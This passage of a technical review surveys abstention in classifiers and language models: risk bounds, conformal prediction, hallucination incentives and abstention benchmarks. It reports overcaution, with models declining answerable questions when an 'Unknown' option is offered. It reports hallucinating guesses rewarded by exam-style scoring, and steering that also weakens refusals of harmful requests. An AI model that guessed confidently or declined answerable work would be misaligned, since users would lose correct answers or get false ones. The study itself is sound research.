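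Li, Sha and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids most of this. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 as the outliers, then applied them unchanged to a test with handwritten digits as the outliers. They measured performance by F1 (higher is better), the harmonic mean of the share of the system's answers that are right and the share of inputs from known classes that it answers correctly.

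| Rule | F1, thresholds fixed beforehand | F1, thresholds chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| OOD score only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score still helps when the thresholds are fixed beforehand, though its advantage over the better single score shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.1. This is encouraging, but it comes from one network and one pair of datasets. The poor choice of thresholds had a much larger effect, lowering the two-score system's result by 5.9 points. The softmax threshold chosen beforehand was 0.927, while the best one for the test was 0.371. An OOD score alone, with its best threshold, did better (30.3) than both scores together with the thresholds chosen beforehand (26.0).

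The theory also supports using two scores more than it supports giving each score its own threshold. Suppose a system declines an input when either r or wg exceeds 0.2. It answers an input for which both are 0.18, a total of 0.36, but declines one for which they are 0.01 and 0.21, a total of 0.22. The optimal rule compares totals, so it would decline the first input before the second. Separate thresholds make sense when developers have no trustworthy weight for adding the scores, or when the two kinds of declined case go to different people.

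### Can an estimator added after training work at all?

All these methods add an estimate of doubt to a network that has already learned its task. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that such an estimate can't reliably show which distant inputs are answerable. Whether the training data determine an answer depends on which rules the model treats as possible. A model that has recovered the true rule can apply it far from its training data, but a network that has only fitted an approximation has no such basis for answering there, and its confidence was never tested on such inputs. They conclude that only a model committed to an exact rule can have a reliable internal signal of when it is right.

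Their experiment uses a radial chirp, a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Because the researchers know the law behind the pattern, they can work out which queries far from the training data have answers that the data determine. The exact model identified these queries, which made up 56.3% of the distant ones. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to them. Distance-based scores ranked them as the most uncertain, so a system using such a score would abstain even though the data determine the answer.

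This is good evidence that being far from the data is different from having no answer. It is weaker evidence against attaching a distance score to a network. The networks got those queries wrong, so a score that made them abstain would have prevented errors, even though a different model could have answered. The experiment also depends on a known mathematical law, and nobody has an exact rule for telling melanoma from a benign mole. Developers should use such a rule where one exists, but otherwise they have to estimate the chance of error from examples.

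### How much developers know about the outliers

If a clinic has only its training photographs, a single score can rank ordinary errors well but will catch only some unknown diseases. Adding an OOD score means guessing what those diseases look like. SIRC is a cautious way to add one, because a bad second score does little harm to its results. The clinic could also leave a few known diseases out of training and check which second score detects them, though this helps only if the next unknown disease resembles the ones left out.

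A clinic that stores the photographs it receives can do better by estimating the density ratio from them, which requires no labelling. It can then add the ratio to the chance of error, with a weight that reflects its own costs. With about 20 outliers per 1,000 photographs, it may need months of images to get a stable estimate, and it would have to repeat the estimate as its patients and cameras change. A new disease won't be in the stored photographs, so the combined score will detect it only if it resembles outliers already stored.

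## Can an abstaining classifier guarantee its error rate?

A clinic whose score ranks cases well still doesn't know how many of its answers will be wrong. Suppose its regulator allows an error rate of at most 1% on answered photographs. Using labelled cases held out of training, developers can calculate an upper bound on this error rate that holds with a stated probability. Good results in published experiments don't prove that the clinic's own system will meet the regulator's limit.

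The calculation works for any classifier and any confidence score. It doesn't require assuming that softmax values are accurate or understanding why the network makes its mistakes, and an auditor can repeat it from the held-out cases. This is the main argument for guarantees in high-stakes uses.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

In the simplest case, the clinic fixes the threshold beforehand. Suppose the system then answers 300 held-out cases, all correctly. If its true error rate on answered cases were b, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when b is 0.0099, so the clinic can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The 5% is the chance that a lucky held-out sample makes the bound too low.

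With e errors among n answered cases, the bound is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 5%, one error in 300 gives a bound of 1.6%. Three errors give 2.6%, although the observed error rate is exactly 1%.

Developers rarely know a good threshold beforehand. If they try many and keep the best-looking one, they partly select for luck, and the 95% no longer holds. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* proposes an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR) to deal with this:

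1. Sort the m held-out cases by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Compute the bound with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ m, rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the permitted error rate, try a more lenient threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by k corrects for trying k thresholds, any of which could look good by luck. With 1,000 held-out cases, k is 10, and 300 answers without an error give an upper bound of 1.8% on the error rate. A bound of 1% requires 528 error-free answers, compared with 299 for a threshold fixed beforehand. The published proof is only a sketch, and it treats each threshold as fixed even though the search uses earlier results to pick later ones. Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of the held-out cases and computing the bound on the other half.

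The researchers tested SGR with δ = 0.1%, using the softmax response as the score. These are the results on images they had not used to set the threshold.

| Images | Error rate, 2% permitted | Coverage | Error rate, 5% permitted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 84.7% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 25.9% | 4.7% | 48.8% |

Every error rate stayed within its limit, but meeting a limit can greatly reduce coverage. On CIFAR-100, the system had to decline almost four fifths of the images to meet the 2% limit. With a very poor score, SGR may not reach the permitted rate, in which case it returns a higher bound.

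The bound also covers only the average error rate over answered cases. If 3% of the photographs a clinic's classifier answers show melanoma, a classifier that labels every photograph benign has an error rate of 3% but misses every melanoma. The researchers list separate control of false positives and false negatives as future work.

### Conformal prediction with a reject option

Conformal prediction, developed by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, gives a set of labels instead of a single one. Developers choose ε, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an abstaining classifier for two classes. The classifier answers when the set holds exactly one label and abstains when it holds both or neither.

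To build the set, developers need a nonconformity score, which measures how strange an input would be if it had a given label. One simple choice is 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label. For each label, the system compares the input's score under that label with the scores of the held-out cases under their true labels, then computes a p-value with the same formula as in anomaly detection. The set contains every label with a p-value above ε.

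Suppose there are 999 held-out photographs, and the classifier gives a new one an 82% probability of being benign and an 18% probability of being melanoma. The nonconformity scores are 0.18 for "benign" and 0.82 for "melanoma". If 300 held-out photographs score at least 0.18 and nine score at least 0.82, the p-values are 0.301 and 0.010. With ε = 5%, the set contains only "benign", so the system answers. With ε = 0.5% it contains both labels, and with ε = 40% it is empty.

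Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. This interpretation can be misleading when the score is based on softmax. If the classifier nearly always gives the right label a probability above 95%, a mole that it rates 50/50 is unusual under both labels, so an ambiguous photograph can produce an empty set. An unknown disease that the classifier labels benign with 99% confidence produces a set with one label, so the system answers instead of abstaining.

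The chosen ε is also not the error rate of the answers. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so

error rate on answers = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label)

With ε = 5%, about 50 sets in 1,000 will miss the true label. If 400 sets hold both labels and 600 hold one, all 50 errors fall among the 600 answers, for an error rate of 8.3%. If 20 of those 600 sets were empty instead, they would account for 20 of the misses, leaving 30 errors among 580 answers, or 5.2%. A clinic can estimate the shares of two-label and empty sets from new photographs without labelling them.

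The formula is exact only if the true label of each case arrives before the next prediction and the system updates immediately. A clinic would normally calibrate once and make many predictions with the same n held-out cases. To keep the rate of wrong sets below ε with probability 1 − δ, developers then have to run the method at a stricter level:

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 500 held-out cases and δ = 5%, the correction is 5.5 percentage points, so the clinic can't promise any ε below 5.5%. With 5,000 cases it is 1.7 points. The error rate on answers is then at most (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label), with both shares measured at the stricter level. (The paper prints ε̃ in this formula, which makes the bound too low.)

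Developers can calibrate separately for groups they can recognise in advance, such as age groups or photographs from each camera, so that a low error rate in one group doesn't offset a high one in another. They can't calculate the exact error rate on answered melanomas, because they don't know how many of the empty sets belong to melanomas, but they can get a cautious upper limit by assuming that none do.

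As with SGR, the system may answer few cases. In a test that started from 100 training examples, at most about 40% of the sets held exactly one label at any ε, so the system declined at least about 60% of cases.

### When future cases differ from the held-out ones

Both methods assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. SGR requires all cases to be independent draws from the same source. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. Neither condition holds if a new disease first appears after calibration.

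Suppose a clinic has shown that its classifier's error rate on known conditions is 1%, and later 2% of the photographs the classifier answers show a new disease. All of those answers are wrong, so the overall error rate rises to about 3%. Testing on more held-out photographs of known conditions would only have made the clinic more certain of the 1% figure.

In *VX-One*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Santillana measured what happens to such inputs in network security. VX-One is a small neural network that classifies network traffic records as normal or as one of several attack families. Santillana left one family at a time out of training, then tested the network on it. The system abstained when its highest softmax value was below a threshold. The default threshold of 0.5 follows from Chow's rule if abstaining costs half as much as an error.

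On the UNSW-NB15 data set, with a threshold of 0.5, the system abstained on 37.5% of unseen attacks and labelled 55.0% as a different attack. Raising the threshold to 0.99 changed these figures to 97.3% and 0.66%. On the CIC-IDS2017 data set, the system abstained on almost no unseen attacks at 0.5 and on only 17.8% at 0.99. Without abstention, it labelled an average of 94.5% of the unseen attacks in that data set as normal traffic. The median softmax value was at least 0.999 for five of the seven attack families, which left almost no room for a stricter threshold.

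These averages count every attack family equally, though the families differ greatly in abstention rate and size. At 0.5 on UNSW-NB15, the system abstained on 92% of one unseen family and 3% of another. On CIC-IDS2017, one family had a single test record and another had five, while the largest had 57,103. The 97.3% figure covers only unseen attacks, so it does not show how much familiar traffic the system would decline at 0.99.

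Santillana did not choose these thresholds with SGR or conformal prediction. Developers using either method would have recalibrated for the second data set, so the poor transfer of a fixed threshold is not evidence against either method. But the developers' held-out data would have contained none of the unseen attacks, so the calculated bound would not have covered errors on those attacks.

Covariate shift causes a milder version of this problem. Rabanser and Papernot tested abstaining classifiers on damaged images and on tissue images from a hospital not in the training data. Accuracy on the answered images fell further below what an ideal ranking would achieve as the damage grew stronger.

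### Why real systems fall short of the ideal

A system that meets its error limit by declining most cases may be useless, so developers also need to know what keeps coverage low. Rabanser and Papernot start from an ideal ranking that places every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier's overall accuracy is a, this ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a, and an accuracy of a/c at a higher coverage c. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

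In the invented skin clinic, a is 92.5%, so the ideal accuracy at 95% coverage is 97.4%. Declining the 50 unfamiliar photographs gives the same coverage but an accuracy of 95.2%, which leaves a gap of 2.2 points.

Each of the five terms in their bound on this gap has its own remedies.

| Cause | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Noise: the input does not settle the label | Extra or repeated labels, training that tolerates wrong labels |
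| A model too limited for the task | A larger network, or training it to imitate a stronger one |
| Misordered scores | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's internal features |
| Too few held-out cases | More held-out cases |
| Imperfect training and shifts in the data | Better optimisation, or adapting the model and reweighting examples to match the new data |

The remedies for noise can correct annotators' mistakes but can't separate classes that look the same.

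In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal on CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, and the gap from the ideal was wider on images that annotators had labelled inconsistently. Of the scoring methods they compared, an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. To test for misordered scores, they suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking is available.

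The five terms only bound the gap, so they don't show exactly how much each cause contributes. A larger network, for example, often improves both accuracy and ranking. The printed definition of the term for limited models also contains a mistake. Suppose a classifier calls every photograph melanoma, 10% of them are, and nothing in the images separates the two classes. At 10% coverage, selecting photographs with perfect hindsight would give 100% accuracy and the classifier's accuracy is 10%, so the gap is 90 points. The noise term is 10 points, the ranking term is zero, and the term for limited models, as printed, is also zero. If that term is instead defined as the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, as in the accompanying text, it is 80 points and the bound holds.

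### AURC, AUGRC and the choice of measure

A better ranking raises coverage at a given error limit, so developers need a reliable way to compare rankings. AURC, the average of selective risk over all coverage levels, can give the worse system a better score. The two invented systems below each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident.

| System | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
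|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

System A is more accurate than B and ranks its errors better, but B has the better (lower) AURC. A's most confident prediction is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% when it answers one case and 50% when it answers two.

Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It instead averages the generalized risk, which is wrong answers as a share of all inputs. For the five predictions from the opening section (right, right, wrong, right, wrong), the generalized risk is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5 as the system answers one more input at a time. The mean is 0.16, compared with an AURC of 0.197.

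For large test sets it depends only on the accuracy a and on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Improving either one always lowers AUGRC. (With only five predictions the formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.16, because it treats coverage as continuous.)

The difference also matters on real data. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared Deep Gamblers' reserve score with the entropy of a network using Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers was more accurate, ranked its errors better and had the better AUGRC, at 0.0044 against 0.0047. Dropout still had the better AURC, because Deep Gamblers made a few confident errors. Only four of its 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of answers. The images behind such confident errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

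Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of the 13 scores on five of the six data sets. But no score consistently beat the softmax response under either metric.

The appropriate measure depends on the decision.

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether one system is safe enough at its chosen threshold | Selective risk, its upper bound and coverage at that threshold |
| Which method is better when the threshold is still open | AUGRC |
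| Which score is better for one fixed classifier | AUROC or AUGRC, which then give the same order |
| Which system to use when the costs are known | Total cost of errors and declined cases |

A clinic that plans to answer only its clearest 10% of cases should therefore look at selective risk at 10% coverage. Confident errors matter there, and AUGRC averages in results from coverages the clinic will never use.

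### Monitoring after deployment

A clinic can restore a guarantee after a change by checking a new random sample of the cases that the system answered. It can't use the labels that dermatologists give to declined cases, because those don't measure the system's errors on answered cases. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence at a fixed threshold, the clinic needs 299 answered cases with no errors. At 30 checks a week this takes ten weeks, during which the old bound may be wrong. If the clinic repeats the test every month and wants 95% confidence across a whole year of results, it needs 546 error-free cases each time.

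Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest adding each newly labelled batch to the existing data, which can reduce the correction to ε. This works only if old and new cases come from the same source. If the clinic has replaced its camera, it should calibrate on new photographs alone and accept a weaker guarantee until it has enough of them.

Some warning signs don't require labels. While the assumptions hold, the share of empty conformal sets can't exceed ε in the long run, so 80 empty sets in 1,000 at ε = 5% would be good evidence that something has changed. But the clinic would get no such warning if the classifier classified photographs of a new disease as benign with high confidence.

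Correcting the probabilities without labels is harder. In Santillana's tests on CIC-IDS2017, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy was at most 0.001 when training and test records came from the same days. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.45 when Santillana trained the supervised models on earlier days and tested them on a later one. Some methods can adjust probabilities for new class proportions using only unlabelled data, but they assume that each class still looks the same and that no new classes have appeared. The later day included port scans, an attack family absent from the training data.

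Retraining with labelled examples of the missing family worked better, though not in every respect. When Santillana added them to the training data as outliers, abstention on that family at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 37.5% to 87.9% on UNSW-NB15, with almost no loss on the known families. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, but the part of the network that only separates attacks from normal traffic improved from an average AUROC of 0.783 to 0.969. In both cases someone first had to recognise and label examples of the new attack, and until that happens the operator has no valid bound on the errors the attack causes.

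## Do these views carry over to language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no fixed list of answers, so it can name a device vendor that was missing from its training for the task, as in the tests on home networks, but it can also invent one. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations. All four grounds for abstaining have counterparts in language models, though some carry over much better than others.

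### What changes when the output is text

The uncertainty view needs new scores for language models. A language model also uses softmax, but over tokens, so the probabilities reflect how likely a wording is rather than how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose someone asks for a person's birthday, and the model gives "30 September" a probability of 40%, "September 30" 35% and "1 March" 25%. No wording gets more than 40%, yet the model puts 75% on one date. Semantic entropy accounts for this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing entropy over the groups. In this example, grouping lowers the entropy from 1.56 bits to 0.81. Another score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

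The anomaly view is harder to apply. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how far a question lies from it. Questions a model should decline to answer can also look ordinary. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model may get the pharmacology right, but it can't give a single correct dose without knowing the weight.

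For language models, the closest thing to the novelty view's unknown class is something that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports tests of six open models on invented terms and entities. The models made up answers to 33.4% of questions about what such a thing means, which take its existence for granted, but to only 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. However, models that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

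Language models also abstain in the text they write, and "I don't know" can take the form of a caveat, a partial answer or a question. Researchers need a grader to decide which replies count as abstaining, and often use a second language model. The grader in AbstentionBench matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so its abstention rates are estimates.

Policy refusals also make abstentions harder to count. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon may have the same wording as an abstention caused by uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues leave out policy refusals and concentrate on questions that nobody could answer definitively. If a test counted both kinds of response together, readers could mistake a strict content policy for good judgement about uncertainty.

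### Why exam-style scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that the rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the error rate for classifying statements as valid or invalid. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once.

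Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so developers who tune a model for such tests are training it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

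They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance it expects −0.2 and should abstain. This is Chow's rule with a cost of abstaining of c = 1 − t, so the abstention view carries over to language models without any change to its mathematics.

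OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. To do so, the model must have a usable estimate of p and act on it.

Developers can also change the reward used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model states its confidence with each answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and loses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between its confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer at 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one at 20% loses 0.04. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it accurately, it expects p − p(1 − p) = p² points. Guessing therefore still earns points on average, but presenting a guess as certain lowers the expected score. Users can then discard answers below the confidence their task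 requires.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested stated thresholds on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their paper. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

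Moon then tested the rule on twelve versions of four small open models, using 1,000 short factual questions. At t = 0.75, all twelve scored worse than always abstaining. The models responded to an explicit option to abstain, but hardly at all to the value of t. Adding one line that told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it.

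Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon gave the models both the threshold and the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four leading models at least moved in the right direction.

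A threshold applied outside the model avoids the problem, because raising it can never increase the number of answers. Moon recalibrated P(True) on labelled questions and answered only when it exceeded t. When the labelled questions came from the test itself, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. When they came from a different set of questions, the method did worse than that line at t = 0.75. As with image classifiers, the held-out cases have to resemble the cases the model will face later.

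### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench brings together 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions. Kirichenko and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining into six kinds.

| Kind of question | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What will the weather be on 1 May 2050? |
| False premise | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Literature? |
| Stale information | Who won last night's match? |
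| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Context lacks a necessary detail | What dose should a dog of unstated weight get? |
| Intent unclear | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? (There are several.) |

In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from almost all on one data set to almost none on a medical one. Model size made hardly any difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

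Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics, where such training raises accuracy. The researchers made problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing information. Giving one of them more time to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out.

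This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, since reasoning training usually rewards right answers and gives nothing for admitting doubt. Tülu 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which also supports the argument. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training problems may also have included few unanswerable ones, which would make it hard for a model to learn to recognize them.

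Newer models still guess often. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was nearly 90%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 38% of all questions and abstained on about 5%. With a penalty of 1 point per error (t = 0.5), it would average about 0.19 points per question. With a penalty of 3 points (t = 0.75), it would average about −0.57, while a model that never answered would score zero.

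### When "I don't know" is an artefact

A higher abstention rate isn't always an improvement. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that all had a definite answer, then added "Unknown" as an extra option. The current version of the paper includes models from 2026. FLD is a set of true-or-false logic problems, and ARC is a set of science questions with four options. The first two columns of figures show accuracy in percent, without and with the extra option.

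| Model | FLD | ARC | "Unknown" chosen on FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4 / 53.0 | 98.4 / 98.8 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9 / 23.2 | 93.8 / 94.0 | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 98.0 | 38.6% |

Labelling the logic options A, B and C made little difference, so the layout isn't the cause. A more likely reason is that "unknown" is a normal answer in logic, where the premises may neither prove nor disprove a statement, whereas a science quiz question always has a right option.

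Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, which they take as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right, so the result would also fit models that could solve about a third of these questions and guessed at the rest. Under the scoring rule above, abstaining on a question with a 66% chance of success is correct whenever t is higher than 0.66. The models also chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, so their abstentions partly tracked difficulty.

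Other results are stronger evidence for an artefact. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One reply included the explanation that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models were probably uncertain already, and the extra option determined whether that uncertainty showed up as an abstention. The models' explanations were also unreliable. For at least 94.6% of these abstentions, they gave the reason that the question was unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

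Training can make the habit much stronger. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied models small enough for a phone (135 million to 3.8 billion parameters) that were trained to imitate a larger model's answers. When the training data included examples of declining, even as few as 1%, these models took an offered abstention option on up to 95% of science questions, where abstaining was never correct. Without the option, they were as accurate as before the training.

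This habit can distort other measurements. Some tests of social bias include questions where the fair answer is "unknown" and others where the context settles the answer. One of Rath's models seemed to improve by 20 points on the second kind, but the gain shrank to less than 5 when Rath counted only the questions the model had answered. Much of the apparent improvement in fairness came from the model abstaining on questions that the context settled.

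Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, may increase abstention less in larger models. In Ling and colleagues' tests of the Gemma 4 family, it greatly increased abstention in the smallest models but made little difference in the largest.

### Thresholds, training and steering

Developers can control abstention from outside the model, train the model to abstain, or change its internal state as it runs.

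In a common form of training, the model writes several replies to each question and is trained towards those that score above the group's average. A method called TruthRL gives right answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus of 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for abstentions, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were right. If one reply is right, five are wrong and two abstain, p̂ is 1/6 and the bonus is 0.67. If five are right and one is wrong, the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.67. *TIAR* adds the bonus after averaging the group's scores, because changing the reward itself would also weaken the signal for the rare right answers to hard questions.

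Pan and colleagues criticise TruthRL for fixing the threshold at 50% whatever the difficulty of the question, but their own bonus changes sign at exactly 50%, so it keeps the same threshold and only strengthens the incentives on either side. Their evidence of improvement is also weak. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets in a single training run, and a fair coin would come up heads at least 17 times in 31 tosses about 36% of the time. More notably, their 8-billion-parameter model did better than three commercial systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on questions whose answer nobody knows.

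Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked why trained abstention often looks better than a threshold. A trained model has one fixed coverage, so they set the threshold to give the same coverage φ and divided the error rate into parts:

risk = r₀/φ − G_ans − ((1 − φ)/φ) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong, and G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong when it answers them all, and then declines 300, including 240 of the 400 it got wrong. That leaves 160 errors in 700 answers, or 22.9%. If training also corrects 35 more answers than it spoils, the error rate falls to 17.9%, although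 the system is no better at choosing what to decline.

Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL's G_dis averaged 84.3%, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on the plain probability of the wording and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage over the semantic entropy threshold came from better answering (G_ans), which lowered its error rate by about 5 points. Feng and colleagues had found much the same for image classifiers trained to abstain.

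Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and afterwards set a threshold on the score from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. At equal coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other training methods. The result against TruthRL is close to a tie, with the new method ahead in only 17 of 27 tests. But its threshold can be moved at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

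These tests used factual questions that have answers. Semantic entropy may do worse on the question about the dog's dose, which leaves out the dog's weight, because a model that always assumes the same weight will give the same number every time and appear certain. Training on examples of missing information might help more with such questions, but the comparison didn't include any.

Steering works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the reason for declining. One pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Other pairs contrast clear with ambiguous questions and harmless with harmful instructions. For each of these three reasons, they averaged the activations x for the two halves of 64 pairs and took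 the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction r̂. They then replaced x with

x + m r̂

as the model ran. In the middle layers of a model with 4 billion parameters, a positive m increased abstention and a negative m reduced it.

Steering so far only changes how often a model abstains, since adding a direction also made the model decline questions it should have answered. The directions also overlap, and steering with one affected abstention for the other reasons. A developer who used the ambiguity direction to reduce needless "I don't know" answers might therefore also weaken refusals of harmful requests. The overlap suggests that abstaining and refusing, though different in purpose, share part of their mechanism, at least in small models.

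### Asking a question instead

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, a language model can ask for missing information. If the dog's owner supplies a weight, the model can give the dose. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, argue that "I don't know" wastes such opportunities. Their benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases in which a model fails because it lacks a document, the question is ambiguous, or the reasoning is too hard for it. The appropriate responses are, respectively, to search, ask the user, and reason in more steps.

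The tested models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were poor at telling these causes apart. The best model identified 55% correctly and GPT-4o 49%. Always choosing "ambiguous" would have been right 38% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did little better at 41%. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of the cases that were too hard for it. A model that mistakes another cause for ambiguity may take up the user's time with questions that don't solve the problem. For example, given a clear request for a yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about London, it might ask whether the user meant London.

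Liu and colleagues propose that the model first write a follow-up question, then use the possible answers to identify the cause of its uncertainty. If the follow-up has one factual answer, the model should search for it. If several answers would be reasonable, it should ask the user. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model probably hasn't understood it and should reason further. This resembles the scheme for sorting restaurant reviews by kind of doubt, but uses a question that people can read and check instead of two numerical scores.

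### Agents that escalate

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a database. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, from the company Scale AI, offer a procedure for deciding when an agent should defer to a person. The organisation first defines what counts as success and runs the agent on representative cases. It then considers possible policies π for human review and picks the cheapest one that is reliable enough:

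minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

C is the expected cost, including the reviewers' time, R is the success rate of the agent and reviewers together, and Y is the target. The chosen policy then has to pass a statistical test on cases that were not used to choose it.

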